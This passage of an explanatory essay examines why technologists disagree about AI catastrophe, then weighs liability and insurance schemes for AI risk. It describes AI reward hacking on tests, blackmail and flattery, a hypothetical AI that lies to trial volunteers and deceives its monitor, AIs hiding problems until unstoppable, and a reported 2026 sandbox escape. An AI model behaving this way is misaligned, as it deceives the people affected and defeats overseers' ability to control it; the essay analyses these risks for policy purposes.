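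Some of the errors were very large. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The forecasters did better on the economy. Most, including Todd, had expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and none have appeared, as Cowen's theory of bottlenecks would predict.

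These scores concern what AI can do and how much money it makes, not whether it is dangerous. The chance of catastrophe is the chance that AI becomes capable enough to cause one, multiplied by the chance that it then does. Suppose one skeptic puts both chances at 10 percent, for a total risk of 1 percent. A second skeptic puts them at 90 percent and 1 percent, for a total of 0.9 percent. If both skeptics learn that AI is certain to become that capable, the first one's estimate should rise to 10 percent and the second's only to 1 percent.

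Caplan is closer to the first skeptic than the second, since he doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon. He admits that AI has progressed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he still scoffs at the idea that it will cause human extinction. To keep his estimate of that risk as low as before, he needs some reason to think that very capable AI will be safe. Caplan once challenged people to say why they feared one disaster more than others. In an exchange on Econlib, Yudkowsky answered by asking which premises of the argument about AI Caplan denied. That question matters more now than it did when Caplan could expect AI to remain weak.

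Cowen resembles the second skeptic more, because he already thinks AI is brilliant. The failed forecasts support his claim that nobody can predict this technology. But most of the errors were in the same direction, and some worried technologists' forecasts held up unusually well. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly outgrows human control, was among the most accurate that Todd examined, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. The part in which humans lose control has not been tested, so this accuracy doesn't show that the scenario is right about the danger. But faster progress leaves less time for the alignment work that Cowen supports.

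## Why technologists with similar values disagree about catastrophe

In the 1990s, several of the best-known skeptics and several of the best-known worried technologists belonged to the same online community, most of whose members were libertarians who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible. Something they did not share must therefore explain their later disagreement.

### From the Extropian list to Mechanize

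The Extropians hoped to use technology to escape aging, death and the limits of the human mind. Max More, who later wrote *The Proactionary Principle*, co-founded their magazine, whose first issue, in 1988, listed libertarian politics as one of its topics. IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, an essay by the sociologist James Hughes, says the Extropians started an email list in 1991 that attracted thousands of subscribers. Another version of the essay, *The Politics of Transhumanism*, adds that most of the young, well-educated American men drawn to the list were radical libertarians.

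In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) wrote that Extropians wanted to push ahead with every kind of technology and get rid of governments along the way. His description would fit many effective accelerationists. But libertarianism was never an official requirement. When Nick Bostrom wrote on the list that Extropians favored something like anarcho-capitalism, a market society without a state, More objected that their principles had never included it. Bostrom (1997) apologized for the mistake.

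Hanson and Yudkowsky were on the list too. Yudkowsky was then promoting superintelligence, and in 2000 he founded an institute to build it sooner. According to The New Atlantis, the institute turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. The next year he and Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias. LessWrong, the main forum for people worried about AI, later grew out of that blog. The two sides have also shared funders. The investor Peter Thiel was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and his foundation later helped launch Emergent Ventures, Cowen's grant program.

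In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated More and two other veterans of the list, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to kill everyone, while More stressed that everyone now alive is dying of old age and that AI could help. Vita-More said "We're not aligned," even though they were all good people who had known each other for decades.

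A more recent split began at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Most of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation and leading funder of research on AI risk. In April 2025, Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu announced that he was starting a company called Mechanize with two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. They planned to build virtual workplaces for AI agents and eventually to automate all work.

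Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* that the company measured its potential market by the wages of all the world's workers, about $60 trillion a year. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, called Besiroglu "a traitor", so she had evidently thought he was on her side.

### Tool or agent

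Perhaps the two sides disagree because one thinks of AI as a tool that people will control and the other thinks of it as an agent they should worry about. Severin Field looked for this pattern in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also paid for the survey.

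The respondents rated nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters. Those who agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives" tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who believed that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents who wanted human-level AI soon also agreed more strongly that the off switch would always work, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

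Field suspects that much of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of his respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, on which the argument for AI catastrophe relies. But familiarity with the idea correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated, and accounted for about 5 percent of the variation. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

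Field also gave each respondent one of four texts at random, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell about alignment and an ordinary news article for comparison. None changed people's views much. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so the survey would have missed a modest effect.

The distinction separates Yudkowsky quite well from Andreessen, who compares AI to a toaster, but not from Hanson, who expects AIs to own property, make deals and obey laws. Verdon and the founders of Mechanize expect capable agents too. These skeptics disagree with Yudkowsky about what the agents will want and whether people can correct them in time.

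*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this case against Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in their book that training will give AIs alien motives. Nobody could have predicted from evolution that people would love ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's eventual preferences will be just as hard to predict.

Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can shape a brain only through genes, which don't record what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, directly adjusts all of a network's connections, much as learning changes a human brain. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, and Barnett and colleagues expect training to shape an AI's values about as reliably.

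This is a good reason to doubt that an AI's motives will be wildly unpredictable. But training rewards what developers can measure, which may not be what they want. For example, if developers reward a programming AI for passing tests, it may learn to cheat on them. Barnett and colleagues themselves count such cheating among the most plausible future risks.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that the misbehavior Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail, flattery and antisemitism, is human rather than alien, and rare. This is only partly reassuring, since people with unchecked power over others have often abused it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs, like Microsoft today, are hard to shut down but far too weak to take over the world. Developers could use that period to find and fix problems, if the problems are survivable and the AIs do not hide them.

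### What kind of disagreement it is

*Why They Disagree* used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into conclusions and premises. It then paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the points on which the arguments conflicted. A disagreement counted as a "root" if it did not depend on any of the others. The table compares the premises the guests used with the roots of their disagreements.

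| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests disagreed mainly about how AI works and what will happen, and much less often about values. Their remaining disagreements were about definitions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the danger is manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligence. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. He also thinks good AIs could help people recover from a failure, whereas Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.

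The researchers say that theories based on worldviews and moral values would not predict this pattern. But Kahan's theory would, because in his theory, worldviews shape beliefs about what causes harm. The researchers make no claim about why the guests believe what they do, so the study can't rule out his explanation.

### Expectations about how the world changes

Two people can understand each other's arguments and still disagree because they start from different expectations about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its study "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", summarized in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024). In April and May 2023 the institute had 22 people exchange arguments for eight weeks. The 11 worried participants were experts recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy,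 which funded the study. The skeptical group was nine superforecasters and two experts, so it is more representative of cautious forecasters than of accelerationists.

| Median forecast | Skeptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at the thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
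| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction, a halved population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The project defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but the groups remained far apart. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

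The participants also looked for short-run questions, most of them with answers by 2030, that would change their minds about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how this works with a worried forecaster who puts the risk at 25 percent. She thinks some reassuring event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. Her present estimate is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

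0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

She will learn a lot either way, but she can't expect to move toward the skeptics on average, because if she expected that, she should already have moved.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5 percent. Still, the worried experts said they would worry less if evaluators found no such abilities by 2030. They are therefore not open to the complaint Barnett and colleagues make against Yudkowsky and Soares, that they would treat any evidence as consistent with their theory.

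The skeptical group mostly assumed that the world changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many of the large mammals there died out. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptical group doubted were useful for forecasting. The podcast study found a similar but much smaller difference, with pessimistic conclusions about AI resting on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47.

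Different starting points may explain why the groups agreed about how capable AI would become this century but gave estimates for the end of human dominance that were four centuries apart. They also fit the foom debate, in which Hanson reasoned from the history of innovation and Yudkowsky from the evolution of the human brain. But "slow change" describes Hanson's view badly, since he accepts that growth could become extremely fast but doubts that one system could outgrow all the others.

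Events since 2023, including the failed forecasts that Todd scored, have supported the worried group's expectations about the speed of AI progress. But this may not have brought the two groups much closer. The skeptics already thought very capable AI was 90 percent likely by 2100, and progress in capabilities would not have changed either group's mind much. The skeptics would respond more to new lethal technologies or to AI systems that actually sought power in harmful ways, while the worried group cared more about results in alignment research.

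These skeptics were still concerned about catastrophe even when they thought it unlikely. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying is 1 percent or 25 percent, because both are "too damn high". An accelerationist with the same estimate might oppose any restriction, so the forecast alone does not explain which AI policies someone supports.

### Tight communities and loose networks

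Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued that a great danger helps to hold a voluntary group together. If this is right, the two sides should be organized differently, with the worried technologists in close communities (high group) and the skeptics in looser networks.

That is partly true. Many worried technologists belong to the rationalist and effective altruist communities, whose members share forums, jargon and funders, and sometimes live together. Andreessen's business network is looser. But Hanson, Cowen and Caplan have worked in the same university department for decades, so skeptics have close communities too.

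The timing also counts against this explanation. Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI before LessWrong existed, when his community was still largely an email list. Hughes writes that most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another one. A closer community formed around the fear later. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous scientists who worry about AI, spent their careers in universities and companies and became alarmed without being part of the rationalist community.

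Effective accelerationism is an even harder case, because its members have a strong group identity but don't fear an AI catastrophe. They add "e/acc" to their names online, trade memes and call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. They also see degrowth as a catastrophe. Verdon has said that "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death".

A defender of the theory could fairly distinguish an identity from a group. Anyone can join or leave e/acc by editing an online profile, so the movement has much less hold over its members than a commune or a regiment does. But if an outside danger helps unite both movements, the need for such a danger cannot explain why one movement fears AI and the other fears the people who would restrain it.

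Communities may do more to maintain beliefs than to create them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The researchers think participants would mostly take such a change as a sign of new evidence, but a wish to agree with their peers would produce the same answer.

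### Money and status

Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* offers a simpler explanation of both movements. It argues that effective altruism and effective accelerationism can justify almost anything their followers want to do, and that both happen to suit people who are getting very rich. It asks where to find a billionaire who adopted either philosophy and concluded that their own fortune was indefensible.

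Field's survey offers weak evidence that financial interest determines opinions about AI risk. It found that people who profit from AI were more likely to think the danger exaggerated than people who are paid to study it. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, where 5 means strong agreement, industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. But no more than 18 industry professionals and 10 safety researchers answered, and people also choose jobs that suit their beliefs. The industry professionals were also the least inclined of the three groups to agree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

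The leaders of AI companies fit the prediction badly. In May 2023, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement warning of the risk of extinction from AI, even though they were selling it. Some observers suspect them of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules end up protecting the firms they were meant to restrain. The New Atlantis also suggests that the technology industry may want regulation to reassure itself of its importance. Both motives are possible, but if the same financial interest can lead one person to dismiss the danger and another to exaggerate it, we can't use it to predict who will worry.

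People lower down in these companies also face mixed incentives. An engineer with stock options has a reason to think the work is safe, but can also enjoy believing it is the most dangerous and important work in the world. Safety researchers may gain grants and prestige when people believe AI is dangerous, and one who concluded that it was safe might have to find another career. Effective accelerationism also offers status to programmers. After years of hearing that their industry had harmed democracy and children, they can see themselves as building civilization.

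People who changed their minds help show how much these motives matter. There was almost no money or prestige in AI risk when Yudkowsky began to worry about it, and he gave up the hopes he had become known for. Hinton left his job at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Self-interest does not explain why either man changed his mind, though it could affect people who enter the field now that it offers careers.

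Barnett's case is less clear. In 2023 he described a future in which people gradually hand power to AIs, whose values then drift until humans are disempowered or extinct. He thought this somewhat likely and "very bad". Two years later he was helping to run a company that aimed to automate the whole economy, and critics accused him of rationalizing. Barnett replied that he had chosen his words poorly, and that he had objected mainly to a violent takeover in 2023 and still did. He still considered the scenario his best guess at how things could go wrong. The timing doesn't show that the company shaped his opinions, since people at least as often start companies because of opinions they already hold.

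The superforecasters are better evidence that people can be skeptical without profiting from it. As far as anyone knows, they had no special stake in AI companies, yet the group they dominated put the risk of existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific writer on AI who is worried about it, writes in *You Better Mechanize* that Mechanize's founders think human-level AI is relatively far off and expect its problems to be remarkably easy. He adds that they do not mind some outcomes that he minds very much, but he does not accuse anyone of greed.

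### Whether AI successors would be a loss

Technologists disagree about whether a world run by AIs would be a catastrophe. Verdon has no special loyalty to biological life, and Hanson regards AIs as descendants. Barnett thinks it would be wrong for AIs to seize power by force, but that it would probably be good, or at least morally neutral, if people transferred power to them through law and trade. Many worried technologists think it would be a catastrophe if humanity permanently lost control, even if nobody died.

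People who differ over which outcomes count as catastrophes can appear to disagree about how likely those outcomes are. Suppose two people both see a 40 percent chance that AIs will take over peacefully and a 2 percent chance that they will do so violently. One counts both outcomes as catastrophes and puts the risk at 42 percent, while the other counts only the violent one and puts it at 2 percent.

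This can't explain most of the gap in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, because the study's definition of existential catastrophe excluded a peaceful takeover that humanity survived. It also doesn't explain skeptics like Andreessen and Caplan, who think AI won't kill everyone, not that it would be acceptable if it did. But it does explain why some skeptics are calm about a future they consider likely.

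The best argument for their view starts from Hanson's point that values change with every generation. Most of us accept this because we care about our descendants and hope they will live well. If AIs could also think, feel and create things of value, it might be mere prejudice to mind that they are made of silicon. Mindplex calls AIs "mind children" and proposes that humans and AIs meet halfway on values. It says that disagreement between people helps drive progress and that disagreement with machines will too.

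Yudkowsky fears successors that value nothing worthwhile, but he does not object to silicon itself. His example is the "paperclip maximizer", an AI that turns people's atoms into paperclips without any hostility toward them. If Hanson became convinced that AIs would be like this, he would presumably mourn humanity, and if Yudkowsky became convinced that they would be wise and happy, he might welcome them. Much of this disagreement about values therefore comes from disagreement about what AI systems will be like.

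Part of it would remain, however. People can reasonably want their own children to have a future even if machines would have better lives, just as a family may refuse to give up its home to happier strangers. A peaceful transfer might also leave people with less choice than Barnett assumes. One of his readers imagined AIs legally buying up farmland for other purposes until people could no longer feed themselves. Barnett agreed that this would be bad, but thought automation would create so much wealth that people could easily live on investments, welfare, gifts and the few jobs that customers prefer humans to do. His answer assumes that AIs will keep respecting human property and paying taxes after they no longer need humans, which Hanson's critics doubt.

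It is hard to know how common this disagreement is. Values played a small part in the podcast study, but guests left 42.5 percent of their value premises unstated, a higher share than for any other type of premise, so the language models had to infer them. A guest who would welcome AI successors may also prefer not to say so on a popular show.

### Whether cultural theory predicted the split

Hanson and Yudkowsky were both technophiles on a mostly libertarian mailing list, and both later wrote for the same blog. Individualism, which they shared, can't explain why Yudkowsky came to fear AI catastrophe and Hanson did not. They disagreed about whether one mind could outpace a civilization, and about whether AIs with different values would be acceptable heirs. One pair of people proves little, but the founders of Mechanize and their critics also came from the same circles and also disagree about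 what AIs will be like.

These beliefs about AI therefore best explain the split, though for some skeptics the acceptance of AI successors matters almost as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's results suggest that some of these beliefs come from habits of thought, such as trust in long theoretical arguments. Neither politics nor income obviously determines those habits. Money and friendship probably make people slower to abandon what they already believe.

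A cultural theorist could reply that the worried technologists stopped being individualists. Yudkowsky now wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centers in countries that defied it, which is far from the Extropian hope of doing without governments. But he began to fear AI long before he called for such controls. According to the theory, a preference for freedom should have made him doubt the danger. Instead, his belief in the danger seems to have overcome whatever preference he had.

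The theory predicts averages better than it predicts individual views. It would have predicted that many libertarians would dismiss AI catastrophe, and many have. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also found that individualists among the public were more supportive of using AI, though the researchers did not ask about catastrophe. But in 1995 the theory could not have predicted which Extropians would become alarmed. Calling Yudkowsky's side a fearful sect and Hanson's a network of individualists describes the split after it happened, and the description is based partly on the opinions it is supposed to explain.

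Researchers could test the theory properly by measuring students' worldviews before they have heard much about AI risk, then following their opinions for several years. The Extropians had to decide what they thought of superintelligence before there were camps to join. Students who take up the subject now find two camps, each with its own heroes and insults, and may choose one because of who belongs to it. *Why They Disagree* warns that disputes over forecasts and causes could harden into conflicts of identity. In that case, worldview would be a better predictor of who fears AI catastrophe among these students than it was among the Extropians.

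## Liability and insurance for risks imposed on others

Libertarians have never agreed on when the law may stop a person from endangering others, so Yudkowsky's wish for a treaty backed by force may be less of a break with individualism than it looks. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick admitted that risky acts pose serious problems for anyone who believes in natural rights. A company that builds a dangerous AI system raises these problems on a very large scale, because it exposes billions of people to a risk they never agreed to.

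### Nozick on risky acts

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. Breaking someone's arm crosses that boundary, while driving past him only risks crossing it, and a society that banned every act with some chance of hurting a bystander would ban almost everything. Nozick considers banning only acts whose expected harm, the probability of an injury multiplied by its size, exceeds some cutoff. But believers in natural rights also hold that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so they cannot consistently set the cutoff above a penny.

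He sees three ways to treat a risky act:

- The law forbids it, even if it turns out to hurt nobody.
- The law allows it if whoever does it compensates the people it actually hurts.
- The law allows it if whoever does it compensates everyone exposed to the risk, hurt or not.

Nozick thinks compensating everyone exposed to a risk would be fairest, but that working out and collecting all the payments would be enormously expensive. For AI catastrophe, the payments alone would be prohibitive. By Jones's figures, a 1 percent chance of death costs an American about $100,000, so a company that imposed it on 340 million Americans would owe about $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. An accelerationist could answer that AI will compensate the public with cures and cheaper goods. Nozick would probably not let the company decide by itself that these benefits are enough. He objects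 that if people may cross others' boundaries whenever they pay full compensation, they keep all the gains from a bargain the others never had a chance to negotiate.

Nozick notes a different problem with paying only the people actually hurt: if nobody could pay for an injury, a rule that allowed the act on condition of payment would in effect forbid it. He suggests that people could partly solve this for ordinary deaths by selling, while still alive, the right to any compensation for their deaths. That right would be worthless after human extinction because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

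Nozick is also fairly strict about people who take risks they could not pay for. He asks, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" He thinks that if the law stops an epileptic from driving, the people made safer should compensate the epileptic, because almost everyone drives and the epileptic might never have had an accident. But he thinks people owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who must give up an especially dangerous process but has other ways to make money. An AI company that could sell safer systems is more like the manufacturer than the epileptic.

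The economist Murray Rothbard thought that allowing force against "risky" activities would justify any tyranny. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes his warning that "the sky is the limit" once such force is allowed. Warren would allow force against an aggressive act, such as an armed robber's attempt to enter a house, but not against one that only makes a crime more likely, such as known robbers meeting for pizza. Training an AI model looks more like the robbers' meeting, which suggests that the state should leave it alone until someone gets hurt. But Warren concedes that his rule does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments, and he thinks it would be acceptable to kill a mad scientist to save the world. Libertarians who share his principles could therefore still disagree about AI because they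 disagree about whether a catastrophe is coming.

### Why libertarians prefer lawsuits to permits

Under a permit system, an official decides beforehand whether a product is safe enough. Many libertarians prefer liability because it leaves companies free to act but makes them pay for the damage they do. The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the most detailed case for AI liability, although he takes catastrophic risk more seriously than the skeptics do.

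In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) starts from the fact that AI developers create risks that fall mostly on other people. Liability makes developers pay for the harm, and they can then look for the cheapest way to reduce it. His comparison of courts and regulators resembles Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge. A regulator has to write rules before a system fails and knows less about it than its developer does, while a jury decides after a particular failure, when experts for both sides can explain what happened.

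Under negligence, a company pays for the harm it causes only if it was careless, so it has little reason to do more than follow established practice. Under strict liability, which the law already applies to using dynamite and keeping tigers, it pays however careful it was. Weil prefers strict liability because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, and companies need a reason to search for new methods.

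Weil was replying to three writers who wanted lawsuits only to fill gaps until regulators took over. The three worried that courts would adapt too slowly and that overconfident developers would ignore the threat of lawsuits. Weil accepts both concerns and wants legislators to settle the liability rules in advance, so even his plan requires a statute.

### What a firm cannot pay

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected cost to other people is

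0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

But the firm can lose no more than it owns, so it expects to pay only

0.01 × $10 billion = $0.1 billion

Suppose a safety program costing $1 billion would halve the risk. It would save other people $5 billion on average but save the firm only $50 million, so a firm that cared only about money would not buy it.

A firm worth $1 trillion could pay in full, but it could also put its riskiest project in a subsidiary with few assets. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Rothbard considered this an illegitimate privilege when the creditors are victims of a wrong rather than lenders who accepted the terms. Without limited liability, courts could collect more, though the owners of a small firm would rarely have anything close to $1 trillion. No lawsuit could follow human extinction, because no people or courts would remain.

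### Hanson's foom liability

Hanson and Weil both propose to collect the money earlier, from accidents that did limited harm but could have been much worse. For every AI system that takes over the world, Hanson argues in *Foom Liability*, there are probably many that would try and fail, or that would escape their owners but lack the ability to do great damage. He would make owners strictly liable for such accidents and set the damages by a formula:

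*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

*D* is what the owner owes and *H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a fixed sum added to the harm, and *F* is a multiplier greater than 1. *N* is the number of conditions, out of eight, that helped to cause the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, had negligent owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property. If *M* and *H* are both $10 million, the owner owes these amounts:

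| Conditions met | Damages if *F* = 2 | Damages if *F* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 4 | $320 million | $1.6 billion |
| 8 | $5.1 billion | $131 billion |

Hanson offers this as a compromise. He doubts that foom will happen, but he wants a policy that does not depend on his estimate or anyone else's. If he is right, few accidents will meet many of the conditions and the rule will cost little. Yudkowsky commented that he "could see it actually helping" if it were enforced worldwide.

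A weakness of the formula is that it counts features instead of measuring danger. Many ordinary AI products are already agents that perform a wide range of tasks. If both features helped cause a routine mistake, such as deleting a customer's files, the court would multiply the damages by four or nine even though nobody was close to catastrophe. But a case in which a terrorist used an obedient AI to design a virus might meet almost none of the conditions. In the formula's defense, a court can count conditions more easily than estimate the probability of extinction, and people who disagree about the risk can bargain over just two numbers, *M* and *F*. Legislators could also write different lists of conditions for different dangers.

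A reply with the same title, *Foom Liability* (2023), appeared on the blog Bayesian Investor. The blogger at first thought the proposal amounted to a near-total ban, then decided that it would be somewhat better than any likely pause. The blogger suggests that financial penalties matter even though no one can collect them after extinction, and worries most about a lab that is too confident to take extinction seriously but rational enough to fear paying for a medium-sized accident.

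Even so, the blogger guesses that liability would supply only a tenth of the ideal incentive. Assuming an international agreement, the reply gives a 55 percent chance to a ban that clever startups would evade, much as Uber got around taxi rules. It gives a 10 percent chance to the hoped-for outcome, a delay of a year or two with more safety research.

### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil would have the court estimate the danger directly. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, has trouble finding volunteers, and lies to people to get them to take part. It also deceives the weaker AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury then finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

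0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. Weil's longer article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a way to "pull forward" the cost of a disaster that nobody could compensate for.

American law is an obstacle to the punitive damages Weil proposes. Courts usually award such damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award he proposes is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislators could drop the requirement of malice, since punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that ordinary damages deter too little.

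A harder question is how a jury could know that the chance was 0.2 percent and not 0.002 percent. Weil admits that this is a formidable problem, but he points out that regulators must also estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and before seeing the system fail. This is a good reply to someone who prefers regulation, but a weaker one to a skeptic who wants neither regulation nor this kind of liability, and who may fear that juries will punish unpopular companies for imaginary disasters.

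The firm's assets also limit this remedy. Suppose the $10 billion firm with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe also has a 20 percent chance of a near miss that reveals the danger first. To make the firm expect to pay for the full $10 billion in expected harm, the court would have to award $50 billion after a near miss, five times what the firm owns. If the firm can pay only $10 billion, its expected payment rises from $0.1 billion to about $2.1 billion, which is still only about a fifth of the expected harm.

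The research institute LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under Weil's scheme, Hugging Face could sue over this near miss, and the court would ask how much worse the breach might have been.

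But companies might learn to prevent embarrassing accidents without making catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer could train a model never to lie to patients without stopping it from lying about something more important. Weil conceded this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would set the highest damages for accidents whose prevention would also do most to prevent catastrophe, but applying that rule requires knowing which accidents those are. If a capable system behaved well until it could no longer be stopped, there would be no earlier accident to punish. Weil accepts that liability works badly if accidents that give warning of catastrophe are unlikely.

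### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make up for a firm's lack of money. If the law required the $10 billion firm to carry $50 billion of cover, victims of a near miss could collect the whole award. A fair premium would be about $10 billion, equal to the expected harm. The firm would then go ahead only if the project was worth that much or if it could persuade the insurer that its system was safer. Weil wants the required cover to grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough money to cover itself could not deploy the model.

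This looks much like a permit, as Weil partly concedes when he calls it a hybrid. Nozick also saw that a law against uninsured risks punishes people who may never hurt anyone, and that a society that applied it to every risky act would not be very free. Defenders reply that a developer can try another insurer if one turns it down, but usually has no alternative to a regulator. An insurer also loses its own money if it is too lax and customers if it is too strict.

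According to Econofact, insurers may be unable to play this role because they have little data on large AI losses and fear the costs could be extremely high. Many customers also depend on the same few models, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once.

Defenders of insurance point to two precedents. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, notes that sellers of cyber insurance question customers about their security and charge less to those with good safeguards. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends copying the federal terrorism insurance program, which requires insurers to estimate each year what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. Both show that insurers can work with unfamiliar risks. However, insurers know the value of the buildings a bomb would destroy, and nobody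 has a comparable estimate of the damage from an AI system that escapes control.

Another model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance but caps their liability, leaving the public to carry the risk above the cap. Weil rejects this model for AI because a cap would limit developers' liability for the worst outcomes, which are the ones he wants them to worry about. A consistent libertarian should reject it too, since a cap on damages subsidizes whoever creates the risk.

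### Insurers and legislators since 2025

Insurers have mostly moved away from AI risk. *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article, reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion immediately. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that this retreat could slow AI adoption and proposes four policies to build an insurance market that would speed it up. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November 2026, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most policyholders had not checked whether they were affected.

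Some insurers sell AI cover. *Underwriting the state*, a newsletter article, describes policies from Munich Re for models that perform badly, and from Armilla for up to $25 million per risk. A $25 million policy would help a hospital whose software fails, but it is one forty-thousandth of the $1 trillion in the example. In October 2025 Semafor reported that OpenAI had at most about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though some sources disputed the figure. A year later Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

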